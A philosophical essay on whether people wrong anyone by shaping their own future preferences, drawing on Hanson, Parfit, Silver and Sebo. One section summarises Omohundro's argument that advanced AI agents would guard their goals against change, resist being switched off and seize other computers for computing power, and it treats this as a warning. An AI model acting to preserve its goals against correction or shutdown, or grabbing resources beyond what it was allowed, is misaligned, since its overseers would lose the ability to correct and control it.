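# Whether Shaping One's Own Future Preferences Is a Moral Wrong or Ordinary Agency

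## The three cases and the question they raise

People can often foresee changes in their own preferences. Someone who takes a job in a bank, has a child or joins a church can usually guess how their wishes will change, and can sometimes speed up the change, resist it or let it happen. Economists and philosophers ask how a rational person should choose under those conditions. There is also the moral question of whether people can wrong anybody by shaping their own later preferences. Most people would say that secretly remaking a friend's wishes wrongs the friend, but few would say that a smoker who trains herself out of wanting cigarettes wrongs herself. Yet in both cases someone decides what a person will want, and on some views of what a person is, the smoker's later self is nearly as separate from her as the friend is.

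A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another, and "values" and "desires" often mean much the same thing. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli (2023) distinguish two ways a preference can change. In the first, a person learns something new. She might stop wanting the fish because she hears it has been out since morning, though what she wants from a dinner hasn't changed. In the second, the want itself changes, and new information doesn't explain why. This may happen to a child who wants to be a firefighter and grows up to prefer tax accountancy. Strohmaier and Messerli call this second kind of change fundamental. They think it occurs, but note an older view that only our information ever changes. If that view were right, there would be little to argue about here, because a later self would differ from the present one only in having more facts.

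### The exchange of 2009

In November 2009, an argument on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, raised the moral question unusually plainly. The cryptographer Wei Dai had published a post there about an idea of the economist Robin Hanson's. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates the post, "Reflections on Pre-Rationality", to November 9. A later post, *Hansonian Pre-Rationality*, explains Hanson's idea that people who learn their beliefs came from an irrational process, such as a religious upbringing or an inherited tendency to paranoia, should come to agree with the versions of themselves who might have ended up believing something else.

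Wei Dai asked why this reasoning should stop at beliefs. People's values depend just as arbitrarily on their genes and upbringing, so the same argument seems to imply that everyone should move toward one common set of values, which he took to count against the idea. Hanson replied in the comments that beliefs are about the world, while values are about the person who has them, so it is reasonable for someone's values to change when the person changes and the world does not. This surprised Wei Dai, who had always considered time consistency, which means ranking the same options in the same way at every time, a standard part of being rational, since without it a person's earlier and later decisions work against each other. Hanson answered that a conflict between what one person wants at two different times is unfortunate, but no more irrational than a conflict between what two people want at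 the same time.

Hanson laid the groundwork for this eight years earlier in *Rationality As Xenophobia And Showing Off* (2001). The usual argument that a person should have consistent preferences is that outsiders can exploit anyone who lacks them. Suppose someone holds B and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She pays a dollar to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, which leaves her with what she started with and three dollars poorer. Hanson pointed out that middlemen can profit in a similar way from any group whose members disagree, and that few people worry about it. He concluded that we should tolerate more inconsistency within one person than we do. Comparing a person to a group raises a difficulty, though, because the three swaps happen one after another. If each moment of a life counts as a separate trader, then every trader got what she wanted at a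 price she was willing to pay, and it is hard to say who was foolish. Anyone who still thinks circular preferences are a defect has some reason to treat a person as one agent over time.

A commenter then moved the argument from conflict to control. If people could easily bind their future selves, and had no direct preference against doing so, they would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Both conditions matter, because binding usually takes some effort or sacrifice, and plenty of people have a second-order preference (a preference about which preferences to have) for leaving their later tastes open. But suppose both conditions hold. The reply compared binding one's future self to owning a slave. A slave owner who could easily do so would want to mold the slave to share exactly the owner's preferences, which raises the question of whether people should treat their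 future selves as their slaves.

As it stands, the slavery analogy proves nothing. An objector pointed out that anyone who owned a slave would also want to make sure that the slave did not die of neglect, and it hardly follows that people should let their future selves starve to avoid treating them as slaves. An owner does some things to a slave because he owns him and other things because any living creature needs them. The fact that an owner would want to mold his slave does not establish which kind of thing molding is. The argument still needs a reason to think that molding is part of what makes slavery bad.

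The revised argument replaced the slave with a friend. Someone who could, with little effort, mold a friend to share exactly their own preferences might not want to, and nobody would call them irrational for holding back. There seems to be no more reason to call a person irrational for leaving their future selves unmolded. This version is better than the first and also more modest, since it shows at most that a person may leave a later self alone, not that they must.

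A commenter then turned it into a moral argument, suggesting that changing a friend's preferences may be wrong because it hurts him by the preferences he has now, whereas future selves don't exist yet and so have no preferences to violate. The commenter added that Hanson, if they had understood his moral philosophy correctly, thinks we should respect the preferences of nonexistent people. This would make his position consistent, since he could treat a later self as a second person even before that self exists. Nobody in that part of the thread asked whether he would be right to do so, though much depends on the answer.

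### Three acts, two possible victims

"Molding" is a loose word for what might be happening in these cases. It means deliberately giving someone, oneself included, the preferences one wants them to have. A person can do this by causing a change that would not otherwise have happened or by preventing one that would have. They can also see a change coming and allow it, which is not molding but is still something they might be responsible for. Whoever holds the present preferences might have a complaint, and so might whoever will hold, or would have held, the later ones. These may be the same person, but what is good according to one set of preferences may be bad according to the other.

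Hanson's blog post *Future Self Paternalism* describes a real case. The economist Robert Fogel left college with two job offers, one from a left-wing youth organization and one from his father, who was in the meat-packing business. His father told him that if he really believed in the cause, he should take the better-paid job and use the extra income to hire several activists in place of one. Fogel saw the sense in this but refused, because he expected to give the movement all the extra money in the first year, less each year after that, and eventually nothing. He worked as an activist from 1948 to 1956.

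Fogel prevented a change, or tried to. He could also have chosen either of the other two acts, and the table shows how each would have looked from either side.

| What the young radical does | By the preferences he has in 1948 | By the preferences of the businessman he might become |
|---|---|---|
| **Causes the change:** joins the firm in order to be rid of his convictions | He destroys the thing he cares about most, though some part of him wanted to | He has the life he wants, and his younger self picked the wants |
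| **Prevents the change:** refuses the job in order to stay a radical | He keeps his convictions and gives up a salary | He never exists if the plan works, and is short of money if it fails |
| **Allows the change:** takes the job for the cause's sake and lets the drift come | He abandons the cause slowly, without having set out to | He has the life he wants, and nobody planned it |

People who allow their preferences to change often influence that change too. *More On Future Self Paternalism*, a reply to Hanson on the same blog, points out that the present self cannot avoid setting the stage for the later one, because it comes first. Fogel could not avoid it either, since both jobs would have changed him over the years, and he knew roughly in which direction. Anyone who says that people may let their preferences change but may not steer them has to distinguish the two, and that distinction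 is hard to draw in ordinary decisions about jobs and marriages.

The table also shows that the friend analogy pairs two cases that share neither a row nor a column. Molding a friend to share one's preferences causes a change, and the person with the obvious complaint is the friend as he is now. When one molds a future self in the same way, one prevents a change, and the only party who could object is the holder of preferences that have not yet formed. A closer match would be hiding books from a friend who is reading his way toward a religious conversion, so that he stays as he is. That seems wrong too, but largely because he wants to go on reading, whereas Fogel's refusal frustrated no wish of his to go into meat-packing.

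Fogel suspected that his father was offering him the job to indoctrinate him. If he was right, both he and his father were trying to decide what he would believe in when he was older. Most readers will probably feel that the son had a right to try and the father did not. Hanson's comparison between one person at two times and two people at one time makes that difference hard to explain.

Prevention also differs from self-binding, which means acting now to limit what one's future self can choose, whether or not its preferences change. Hanson's second example was Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who wanted to commit his future selves to giving at least a tenth of their income to charity in poor countries. Ord replied in the comments that he was guarding mainly against a change in his preferences rather than his beliefs. He feared that he would come to care less. His pledge did nothing directly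 to keep him generous, but it made a breach unpleasant, since he would feel bad about breaking it for poor reasons and other people would look down on him. If he grows selfish and keeps the pledge anyway, there is an actual selfish Ord who gives the money and can complain about it. The prosperous conservative whom Fogel prevented is a merely possible preference-holder, someone who would have existed only if Fogel had chosen otherwise.

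### Irrational and wrong

The 2009 thread mixed two questions. Hanson and Wei Dai began by disagreeing about what is rational, meaning roughly what serves a person's ends given their beliefs. The slave analogy introduced a moral question, whether an act wrongs someone. To wrong someone is to fail to treat them as they have a claim to be treated, which differs from acting foolishly or making the world worse. An owner who molds his slave with little effort may be perfectly rational, but he still wrongs the slave. A man who burns his own lottery winnings for a bet is foolish, but he wrongs nobody unless he wrongs his later self.

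The debate about Fogel shows that one can say a good deal about the first question without addressing the second. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good, and the usual excuse for it is that they are ignorant or irrational. Hanson was puzzled because Fogel and Ord should have expected their older selves to be just as smart and better informed. *More On Future Self Paternalism* gives several answers. A person binding a later self need only be more rational than that self will be at its weakest moment, which is not difficult. People who leave college spend less time on the kind of thinking they did there and may get worse at it. Years in a business that expects its staff to act as if they believed in the pursuit of profit may also weaken their concern for justice without showing that concern to be mistaken.

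These are decent reasons for a young radical to trust his present judgment over his later one. The reply also includes reasons to trust the later one, since age brings more time to learn and reflect. But suppose the radical is right, the businessman would be wrong, and the radical can know this in advance. Among adults, being right about politics does not usually entitle anyone to determine what another person will think. So showing that the young man is rational leaves the moral question open, unless there is some reason why it does not arise within a single life. Viganò (2023), however, in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, counts prudence toward one's present and future selves as a moral requirement, so some of what looks like mere folly would be a moral failing.

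The difficulty comes out most clearly as a set of claims, each of which has something going for it.

1. Molding a friend to share one's own preferences wrongs the friend, even if he is glad of it afterwards.
2. A future self with different preferences has the same claims against the present self that a friend has.
3. A person who takes steps to keep their present convictions wrongs nobody.
4. Preferences that nobody has, and that nobody may ever have, give no one a claim.
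5. It would be wrong to make a willing servant, a being made so that it wants to serve and has no contrary desire, and the servant would be the one wronged.

If a future self is in the position of a friend, and molding a friend wrongs him, then Fogel's refusal looks like a wrong, though hardly anyone believes it was. The simplest reply is that a friend has preferences, while the conservative Fogel prevented never had any. That may well be correct, but it explains the wrong done to the friend entirely by what he wanted beforehand. A willing servant wanted nothing before it was made and doesn't object afterwards. Anyone who thinks its maker wrongs it therefore needs another account of what is bad about molding, and that account may also cover future selves.

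People have taken four positions on these claims. The first is that people can act only from their present preferences, so they do well to protect them, much as Steve Omohundro argued that artificial agents would protect their goals. The second is that a future self is owed what any other person is owed, so fixing its preferences in advance can wrong it. The third is that shaping one's own preferences is ordinary agency, like taking up the piano or giving up drink, and needs no more justification than other decisions about one's own life. The fourth is that the present self and its future selves should share the decision, perhaps by settling on compromise preferences that leave all of them better off.

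## The view that present preferences should be protected

The best-known argument for keeping one's preferences as they are is about machines. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced artificial agents would tend to guard their own goals, whatever their design. The same reasoning applies to any agent, human or artificial, that can foresee a change in its preferences and does what it expects will best achieve what it wants.

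### Scoring a change by present preferences

Omohundro gave a short version of the argument in a conference talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An agent that can alter itself has to treat self-alteration as one of its possible actions, and an unusually serious one, because it affects every choice the agent makes afterwards. To decide whether to go ahead, the agent can only judge the results by the preferences it has now. If it changed them, it would spend its future pursuing something else, which is nearly always a loss by its present preferences.

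Omohundro's example is a book-loving agent that an arsonist could turn into a book-burning one. He gave no figures, but suppose the agent will save 100 books if left alone and burn 100 if the arsonist succeeds. Under its present preferences, each book saved adds a point and each book burned subtracts one. The preferences the arsonist wants to give it reverse those scores.

| What happens | Score by the present preferences | Score by the arsonist's preferences |
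|---|---|---|
| The agent stays as it is and saves 100 books | +100 | −100 |
| The arsonist changes it and it burns 100 books | −100 | +100 |

The agent decides by the middle column, where the change lowers its score by 200 points. It has no reason to consult the last column, since it doesn't have those preferences yet. It should accept some loss to avoid even a small risk of the change. If the arsonist has a one in ten chance of succeeding, the agent can expect 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80 points instead of 100, so it should be willing to give up as many as 20 books to be rid of him.

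An agent may resist gaining a new preference even if it would keep its old ones. In a later version, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro imagined a chess-playing robot that somebody wants to teach to value checkers as well. The robot would resist, because playing checkers would take time away from chess.

An obvious objection is that the changed agent would be content, since it would want to burn books and would burn them. If the aim is to get what one wants, it might even be sensible to adopt preferences that are very easy to satisfy. Omohundro's answer depends on what the agent's preferences are about. A chess robot that only wants the highest possible number in its internal record of wins can change the number directly. But if it wants to win actual games, changing the number doesn't help. Many human preferences are of the second sort. A mother who wants her children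 to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring whether they were, however peaceful she would feel afterwards.

In the talk, Omohundro listed three exceptions, all of which arise because an agent's utility function (the numerical score it gives to each outcome) has to be stored physically. An agent whose goal was to spend as much time as possible with a stored utility function equal to zero could do best by rewriting it. An agent short of memory might delete parts of the function that it never expected to use. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict might give itself a real desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and let its opponents see this so that they would be less likely to attack.

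The 2013 version adds cases in which a system might change its goals under pressure. A very poor system might accept money to start promoting a marketer's products. One that has lost a war might agree to changes that keep some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction, and a criminal one might adopt law-abiding goals to stay out of prison. In each case, the agent still judges by its present preferences. If the book-lover's captors will destroy it unless it agrees to divide its efforts between books and newspapers, it can expect to save perhaps 50 books by agreeing and none by refusing. Omohundro called such situations rare and artificial. That seems right for the agent that wants a zero, but defeat and poverty are not rare, and people do accommodate their conquerors and employers.

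Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires even this much. An agent is irrational in the relevant sense if it fails to take the means to its goals. The book-lover has not abandoned its goal while it still wants to save books, and once it has abandoned that goal, not saving them is no longer a failure to pursue its goals. On this view, keeping a goal may well be useful, but there is no moment at which giving it up is a mistake. The argument is more convincing for a goal that an agent simply drops than for one it takes steps to lose. If the book-lover unlocks the door for the arsonist, it does so while it still wants the books saved, and it can foresee what will happen to them.

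### Trades that exploit a change of mind

A separate argument for stable preferences is that people without them lose money. Omohundro defines exploitation as losing resources with no compensating benefit by one's own values. The usual example is the trader with circular preferences who paid three dollars to end up where she started. But someone whose preferences are orderly at every moment can still be exploited if those preferences change.

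Suppose a woman has a ticket to a football match on a night in December. In March she decides she would rather go to the opera that night, and pays a dealer $10 to swap it for an opera ticket. By June she prefers football again and pays him $10 to swap it back. She now has the ticket she started with and $20 less, and she has seen no opera because the performance isn't until December. Although she preferred opera in March and football in June, at both times she would rather have had a football ticket and $20 than a football ticket alone.

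If she had known in March what she would want in June, she could have kept her money by not exchanging the ticket. But with that foresight, she would also have been willing in March to pay for an opera ticket that nobody could exchange, or for something that kept her from losing her taste for opera. An agent with fixed preferences never has to pay the dealer twice or pay to protect itself from its own future preferences.

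Hanson's reply in the 2009 exchange was that two people can be in conflict without either of them being irrational. To apply it here, suppose the ticket belongs to a married couple, and either of them can exchange it without asking the other. He likes opera and pays $10 for the swap, then she likes football and pays $10 to reverse it. The dealer has made the same $20 from them. Nobody would tell the husband that his liking for opera was irrational, or the wife that she ought to have had his tastes. The sensible advice is that they should talk to each other before they go to the dealer. (The philosopher Richard Pettigrew takes up exploitability too, in arguing that present and future selves should share their decisions.)

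The reply rebuts the claim that changing preferences are irrational in themselves. It is less reassuring as advice, because the woman in March cannot talk to herself in June and can only guess what she will want and act first. Still, the married couple's case raises a moral question that is easy to miss in the single person's. If the husband could slip his wife a drug that made her love opera, they would save the $10 she pays to reverse the swap, but the saving would plainly not entitle him to do it. If a person may change her own later tastes in a way that he may not change his wife's, something other than the money saved must justify it.

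### Giving up a preference in order to satisfy it

Macintosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, agrees with Omohundro that an agent should judge a change by its present preferences, but he thinks those preferences will often give it reason to change. Wanting something can keep a person from getting it, as when a lender would be more willing to lend to a borrower who was less fond of money. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is another example. Someone offers you a million dollars if, by tonight, you want to drink a poison tomorrow that would make you sick for a while. You get the money whether or not you drink the poison, but the prize is your only reason to want to drink it, so you need a different set of wants.

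In one of Macintosh's own cases, he has many marbles, you have none, and you want as many of his as you can get. Tired of guarding them, he offers you 5 on condition that you come to want exactly 5, so that you would pass up any chance to steal more. If you refuse, you get nothing. Since you now want as many marbles as possible, and 5 is more than 0, you should give up that preference. His general test is that a set of preferences is rational to keep only if switching to another set would not better satisfy the original one.

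In the harder version, he will give you the 5 marbles only if you come to hate marbles. You will then have 5 marbles forced on you and wish you had none. Macintosh thinks you should still accept, because your choice must be based on what you want when you make it, and at that point you want marbles.

That conclusion is hard to accept, and he considers several objections to it. One is that a prudent person gives weight to wants she can foresee as well as those she has. Macintosh answers that she can't always do this. He would like to spend his money on movies, but at fifty he will wish that he had bought a house. If he treats both preferences as current, he must prefer movies to a house and a house to movies, and nobody can act on that. This argument seems too quick, because a father whose two children want different holidays can ask how much each of them minds without having a contradictory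 preference himself. Macintosh has a better point when he asks why his future wish for a house should matter to him now if he doesn't care about it now. On his account, a prudent person is someone who already wants her later wants satisfied.

Another objection is that nobody can satisfy a preference by getting rid of it, because the preference is gone by the time the marbles arrive. Macintosh replies that people who buy life insurance aren't irrational, even though they want their families to be secure after they die, when they will want nothing. He distinguishes satisfying a preference, which only requires that the thing wanted comes about, from the utility a person gets when it comes about while she still wants it. Rational choice, he says, aims at satisfaction. The same distinction explains why the chess robot doesn't tamper with its score.

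The last objection Macintosh considers is that people *are* their present preferences, so changing them would be a kind of suicide, and the person would not survive to benefit. He answers that people can change and remain themselves, depending on how the change comes about. He imagines Christ facing an empire that will attack his people unless he is truly willing to retaliate. If Christ decides to become someone who would strike back because this would prevent all the harm, he is still Christ, even though his values now resemble Dr. Strangelove's. He would no longer be Christ if someone wiped his brain and installed the same values against his will.

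Macintosh's Christ does what Shulman's agent does when it acquires a taste for revenge, so Macintosh treats as standard a case that Omohundro set aside as odd. Omohundro and Macintosh both judge by present preferences, and they differ mainly over how often those preferences give an agent reason to remove them. Suppose the father of Fogel, the young radical from Hanson's blog, had offered to fund the youth organization for fifty years if his son sincerely came to love the meat-packing business. Judged by his convictions of 1948, Fogel should probably have accepted and worked hard to become the man he was afraid of turning into, even though the argument began as a defense of those convictions.

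### From a loss to a wrong

Even where Omohundro's argument favors keeping a preference, it doesn't settle whether changing that preference would be wrong. If the agent started out wanting to burn books and a librarian could convert it, the same calculation would imply that it should expect a loss of 200 points and fight the librarian off. The reasoning works equally well for a saint, an arsonist and a machine that thinks only about chess, because it doesn't depend on whether their preferences deserve protection.

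The chess robot also resists being switched off, and it breaks into other computers because more computing power means more chess. Omohundro meant this as a warning and compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess. The robot's drive to get computing power does not establish a claim to other people's computers, and its drive to keep its preferences does not establish a claim to keep them. To show that changing someone's preferences wrongs them, one has to show that they are owed something, not just that the change rates badly by their current preferences.

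In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a co-author made a related point. An agent who believes an act is wrong may have a reason not to let its goals change in a way that would lead it to act that way later. But that reason comes from the moral belief, so an argument about rationality alone can't rely on it. If Fogel thought that abandoning the workers was wrong, he had a moral reason to avoid becoming someone who would abandon them. But he would have wronged the workers by doing so, and it remains unclear whether he would also have wronged himself.

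In an older LessWrong post, *Value Deathism*, Vladimir Nesov attacked people who accept that later generations will have different values. Hanson had written that this would be "ok (if not ideal)", since our own values differ from our ancestors'. Nesov compared this attitude to deciding that death is unavoidable and then persuading oneself that it is good, or that it isn't real. He separated two questions that are easily confused, whether we can stop values from drifting and whether the drift is bad. He argued that the drift is not OK, however hard it may be to prevent, because a future run according to other values will be worse by ours than it could have been. If the change were gradual, it would look less alarming, but the result would be the same.

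Several commenters questioned whose values counted as "ours". Change seemed likely and tolerable if the word meant the opinions of educated Westerners today. Losing something that nearly all human societies have shared, such as the view that one shouldn't stab a person who has just saved one's life, would be much worse, but past changes gave little reason to expect that. Another commenter granted that drift is bad, strictly speaking, but said that his present values included a wish for future decisions to be made by people who had seen what the future was like. Another said that our ancestors disapproved of lending at interest and would probably have changed their minds if they had seen a modern economy. But they would have done so by learning a fact about loans, and what they wanted from an economy might have stayed the same.

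The sharpest reply used puberty as an example. Puberty has changed what nearly every adult wants, and the commenter asked Nesov whether he was significantly worse off for now valuing sex. An adult's approval is weak evidence that the change was good, because the change shaped the preferences he is judging it by. Someone converted to book-burning would approve of the conversion just as warmly. But a ten-year-old who finds sex disgusting is no more neutral, and it is difficult to say why his judgment should be the one that counts.

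Nesov was right that tolerating a change doesn't make it good by one's present values. But his "not OK" combines two claims. The first, that the changed future is worse by our present values, is nearly true by definition. The second, that it is wrong to let the change happen, needs a separate argument.

### A right to stay as one is

Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, offers such an argument for individuals. It concerns transformative experiences, which alter a person's core values in ways she may be unable to predict. Having a first child is the standard example. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi had argued that people have a right to make such choices for themselves and discover who they will become, so others may not casually stop them. Silver adds the opposite right, self-affirmative autonomy, which entitles a person to decline such a change and affirm the life she has led and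 the person she has been.

Silver begins with *The Terminator*, in which Sarah Connor meets a man from the future and learns that she will have a son on whom humanity's survival depends. Silver changes the story so that the man demands that she become pregnant. Perhaps she ought to, given the stakes, but Silver thinks that demanding it might still wrong her. In another example, Samuel is a strong student of seventeen whose parents could make him skip his last year of school and start university early. Silver thinks that forcing this on him would wrong him, even if it made him happier in the end. Silver argues that the interruption of Samuel's plans doesn't fully explain the wrong, because it would seem wrong to impose the change even on a young adult who had no other plans.

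The right rests on self-authorship. People have helped to make themselves what they are through years of their own decisions, and Silver holds that without such a history they would have only urges and no values of their own. The right therefore does not depend on how good the person is. Someone who has made himself mediocre has as much right to stay that way as anyone else, although a bully may forfeit the right because his way of living violates the rights of others. People who have only just become autonomous, which would seem to include many seventeen-year-olds, have little self-authorship to affirm, and Silver accepts the awkward consequence that the right protects them less.

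Self-authorship identifies something that a person is owed, which Omohundro's argument does not. It also helps explain why most people feel that Fogel had a right to try to settle his own future beliefs and his father did not. Fogel had formed his convictions himself, and his father interfered with that work by trying to talk him out of them with a salary. The interference was mild, though, because Fogel could turn the job down.

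A right to refuse a change does not make it wrong to choose one, just as a patient who may refuse an operation does nothing wrong by having it. Silver accepts this, since he endorses Akhlaghi's right along with his own and says that undergoing a transformation is often permissible. He thinks only that a person who transformed herself for no reason would fail to respect herself. So the right allows people to keep their present preferences but does not support a general duty to protect them.

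Under some moral theories, people must choose careers for the good they can do or give away so much that their lives would be quite different. Such demands are usually judged by how much they reduce a person's well-being, but Silver points out that they may also require her to become someone else, and so to give up a right even if she ends up happier. He then suggests that people may owe it to themselves to affirm their autonomy, in which case a person who does what morality requires may wrong herself.

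This is hard to reconcile with what Silver says about caprice. A woman who agrees to have a child to save humanity has about as good a reason as anyone could have, so by that standard she has not failed to respect herself. Silver could answer that she still loses authorship, however good her reason, because she changes to meet others' needs and against what she would have affirmed if left alone. But his view then faces an older puzzle about duties to oneself. If I owe you money, you can release me from the debt. Similarly, if Sarah Connor has a duty to herself to stay as she is, it seems she could release herself simply by agreeing to change. To avoid this, Silver would need to show either that she cannot release herself from the duty or that she owes it to some other party, such as the earlier self whose choices made her who she is.

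The right also gives present preferences no priority over later ones. If Fogel had taken the job and grown conservative through twenty years of his own decisions, the businessman would have authored his convictions just as the young radical had authored his. The businessman would have had the same right to stay as he was, and the radical could not have appealed to self-authorship to deny it.

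## The view that a future self is owed what another person is owed

Silver's right to stay as one is gives the conservative businessman no complaint against the young radical, who acted years earlier. He may well have one under the second position, which holds that a future self counts morally much as another person does. The philosopher Derek Parfit probably did the most to make this idea respectable. He came to it by asking how closely the parts of a long life are connected.

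### Degrees of connection

*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) described two ways a person can be related to himself at another time. One is connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. The other is continuity, a chain of such links. A woman of seventy may remember nothing of a certain day when she was twenty, so memory does not connect her to it. There is still continuity of memory if, on every day since, she could remember the day before. Connectedness comes in degrees and usually grows weak over forty or fifty years.

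In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used this point against the belief that a rational person must care equally about all parts of his future. He argued that connectedness is part of what gives people reason to care about their own futures, so it can't be irrational to care less where there is less of it. Distance in time alone doesn't justify caring less, since a person is about as closely connected to himself next month as to himself tomorrow. Parfit considered the objection that every part of a person's future is equally his, and thought it true but trivial. The birds outside his window were in one sense as much his relatives as his children were, because he and the birds had a common ancestor, but this gave them no claim to an equal share of his estate.

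Parfit's main example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing that it may bring him an early and painful death in fifty years. Suppose, with invented figures, that smoking gives the boy 6 units of pleasure now and will cause him 50 units of suffering later, and that he cares a tenth as much about that distant self as about himself today. He therefore counts the suffering as only 5 units, less than the pleasure, and prefers to smoke, although his life as a whole will go 44 units worse. If Parfit is right, the boy need not be making a mistake in reasoning, unless a tenth is too little to care.

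Parfit thought great imprudence plainly deserved criticism, so if it was not always irrational, it had to be morally wrong. The boy imposes on his future self a risk he would have no right to impose on anyone else, and that self, like later generations, has no vote and cannot defend himself. Parfit suggested that moral theory could condemn the boy for adding to the suffering in the world, whoever suffers, or could hold that people have special obligations to their future selves, as they do to their parents or pupils.

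What I owe my future self depends on whether it is like a stranger or like someone to whom I have a special obligation. I owe it to strangers not to give them cancer, but I needn't pay for their comfortable retirement. If my future self is like a stranger, I needn't pay for mine either, though prudence was traditionally thought to require more than that. A special obligation would explain why I should do more for my future self than for a stranger, but it has to rest on a special tie between us, and Parfit's argument starts from the premise that this tie weakens.

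Viganò reaches a similar conclusion while avoiding the dispute about what persons are, in which Christine Korsgaard accused Parfit of overlooking what people do to unify their lives. Viganò treats a person's successive selves as if they were distinct agents, each equally entitled to live by its own principles. The present self has more power than the later ones only because it comes first, which is not a merit. She concludes that it must not destroy what any later self would need regardless of its values, including health, education, an income and the freedom to think critically. For instance, a girl training to be a professional athlete should get enough other schooling to live differently if she stops caring about sport. Viganò calls the later self's claim to these things a right to an open present, after the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future.

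This gives the future self something definite without requiring anyone to guess its tastes. It also restricts molding less than one might expect. When Fogel turned down the meat-packing job, he left his older self with his health, his degree and his wits, so by Viganò's standard he seems to have wronged nobody. If he had kept his convictions by making himself unable to weigh an argument against them, he would have taken away an ability that any later self could use. Her principle seems to rule out certain ways of shaping later preferences, but not the aim of shaping them.

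### The Russian heir

Parfit also imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him and that, if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In the 1973 version, he asks her to regard the man who then seeks her consent as only his later self. Parfit had changed this to "his corrupted later self" by 1984.

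The husband loses his ideals, and in middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. Normally he could release her. As Parfit points out, a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to ignore any later order can still call off the attack. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may ignore his begging, but only because addiction impairs his judgment, and the husband has no such impairment. So if the wife thinks she is still bound, she must think she made her promise to somebody else, the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. She would be like someone who promised a dying friend to look after his children.

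Parfit claims only that the wife might see it this way, and that this could express her beliefs better than saying that her husband is the same person. Most readers will find the thought appealing. But the case is awkward support for the view that future selves have claims, because the claim the wife responds to belongs to a past self and counts against a later one. If the two men really are like two people, the younger has signed away an inheritance that would otherwise have gone to the older. Someone who did this to a friend because he foresaw that the friend would turn selfish would wrong him, unless the peasants had a right to the land all along. If they did, the young man is entitled to bind his later self because of what they both owe the peasants, and it makes no difference that he came first.

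Parfit noticed a related asymmetry in promises. I can promise to help you and all your later selves, just as I can promise to help your children. It is less clear that I can promise on behalf of all my later selves that they will help you, since I can commit only myself. So the young Russian can bind his wife, but he may not be able to bind the older man.

### You and Doug

Parfit's argument is strongest across decades, when the connections between earlier and later selves have grown weak. This afternoon's self and tonight's are still closely connected, so his account gives little reason to treat them as two people. In *The Just Soul*, Sebo argues that even closely connected selves can have claims on each other.

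Sebo begins with a road trip. You want to leave early tomorrow, but your friend Doug will want to drink tonight, and if he does, you can't. You could offer him a late night tomorrow in exchange for an early one tonight. Or you could pour away his beer, slip him a sleeping pill and lock him in his room. Most people think you owe it to Doug to bargain with him rather than coerce him. But if you are the one who will want to drink, most people think you may lock yourself in your room. Sebo asks what explains the difference and rules out the possible answers one at a time.

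Suppose you are a poet who gets up early and seldom drinks. Doug plays punk rock, starts his day with a six-pack and wanders the city until five or six in the morning. An evil scientist scans both your brains, destroys your bodies and builds a single new one. From six in the morning to six in the evening it has your memories, beliefs and desires, and for the other twelve hours it has Doug's. Neither of you remembers the other's hours. You now have much to disagree about, including sleep, health and tattoos. You could pass notes and agree on rules, perhaps four hours' sleep each and only tattoos that can be covered up. Doug could instead take drugs every night that leave you helpless all day, and write to you that you will never publish again unless you obey. Sebo thinks it is clear that sharing a body gives Doug no right to do this, though it does give each of you more right to interfere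 with the other than before. If fair rules require Doug to be in bed by two and he refuses, you may in an extreme case put a sleeping pill in his food.

Next the scientist joins your memories, so that each of you wakes up remembering what the other did, thought and felt. You can no longer keep secrets from each other, and you may now disagree about new things, such as whether Doug may tell his friends your secrets. But bargaining also becomes easier. If you decide to have two drinks and come home at a reasonable hour, Doug will remember that you meant it as a compromise. He can threaten you just as easily, by thinking of a threat that you will later remember. Sebo again finds that the duty to compromise remains.

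After a further operation, most of your beliefs and desires carry over from one shift to the next. You come to like Doug's music and he comes to like your poetry. When you both want a holiday, either of you may book the hotel, because his decision is also yours. This is the first change that stops some matters from being questions of justice, and it does so only because you no longer disagree about them. You still want an early start and Doug still wants a late night, so you are still not entitled to drug him.

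In the last step, you begin to tell one story about yourself, saying "I" instead of "we" and "how I feel at night" instead of "Doug". By default, you each try to do what is best for the whole human being. That often settles things, and you decide that, all told, you would like to drink a little. When it doesn't, you are in the second of Sebo's two opening cases, that of a person on a road trip who wants an early start and knows he will want to drink tonight. Sebo argues that if the duty existed at every earlier stage, a change of pronouns can't have removed it.

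Sebo explains why the duty survives by appealing to what John Rawls, following David Hume, called the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which rules of justice are both possible and needed. The parties want different things from life and have to share a territory and scarce resources. They have roughly equal powers, care partly about themselves and partly about others, and can hurt one another. The day self and the night self meet all these conditions, since they share a body as their territory and sleep and health as their resources. They therefore owe it to each other to live by fair rules, and may coerce each other only as far as enforcing those rules requires. There is a presumption against locking tonight's self in his room, but people who share a body come into conflict so often that they may override it far more often than friends may. Sebo compares the relationship to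 family membership, which changes what people owe each other but does not exempt them from morality.

The thought experiment may be persuasive partly because of the order of events. Doug starts with a body and a life of his own, and the scientist takes them from him. We may still credit him with rights because we remember what he lost. If a poet who has always been one person gradually acquired a taste for late nights, few people would say that a second holder of rights had appeared at some point. Sebo can answer that only her present situation matters, and that if she now disagrees with herself about how to live, she is in the circumstances of justice. But then the argument rests on the principle about justice, and Doug's story only illustrates it. The principle also sets a low bar, since even occasional disagreement is enough, such as wanting cake at dinner and regretting it at breakfast.

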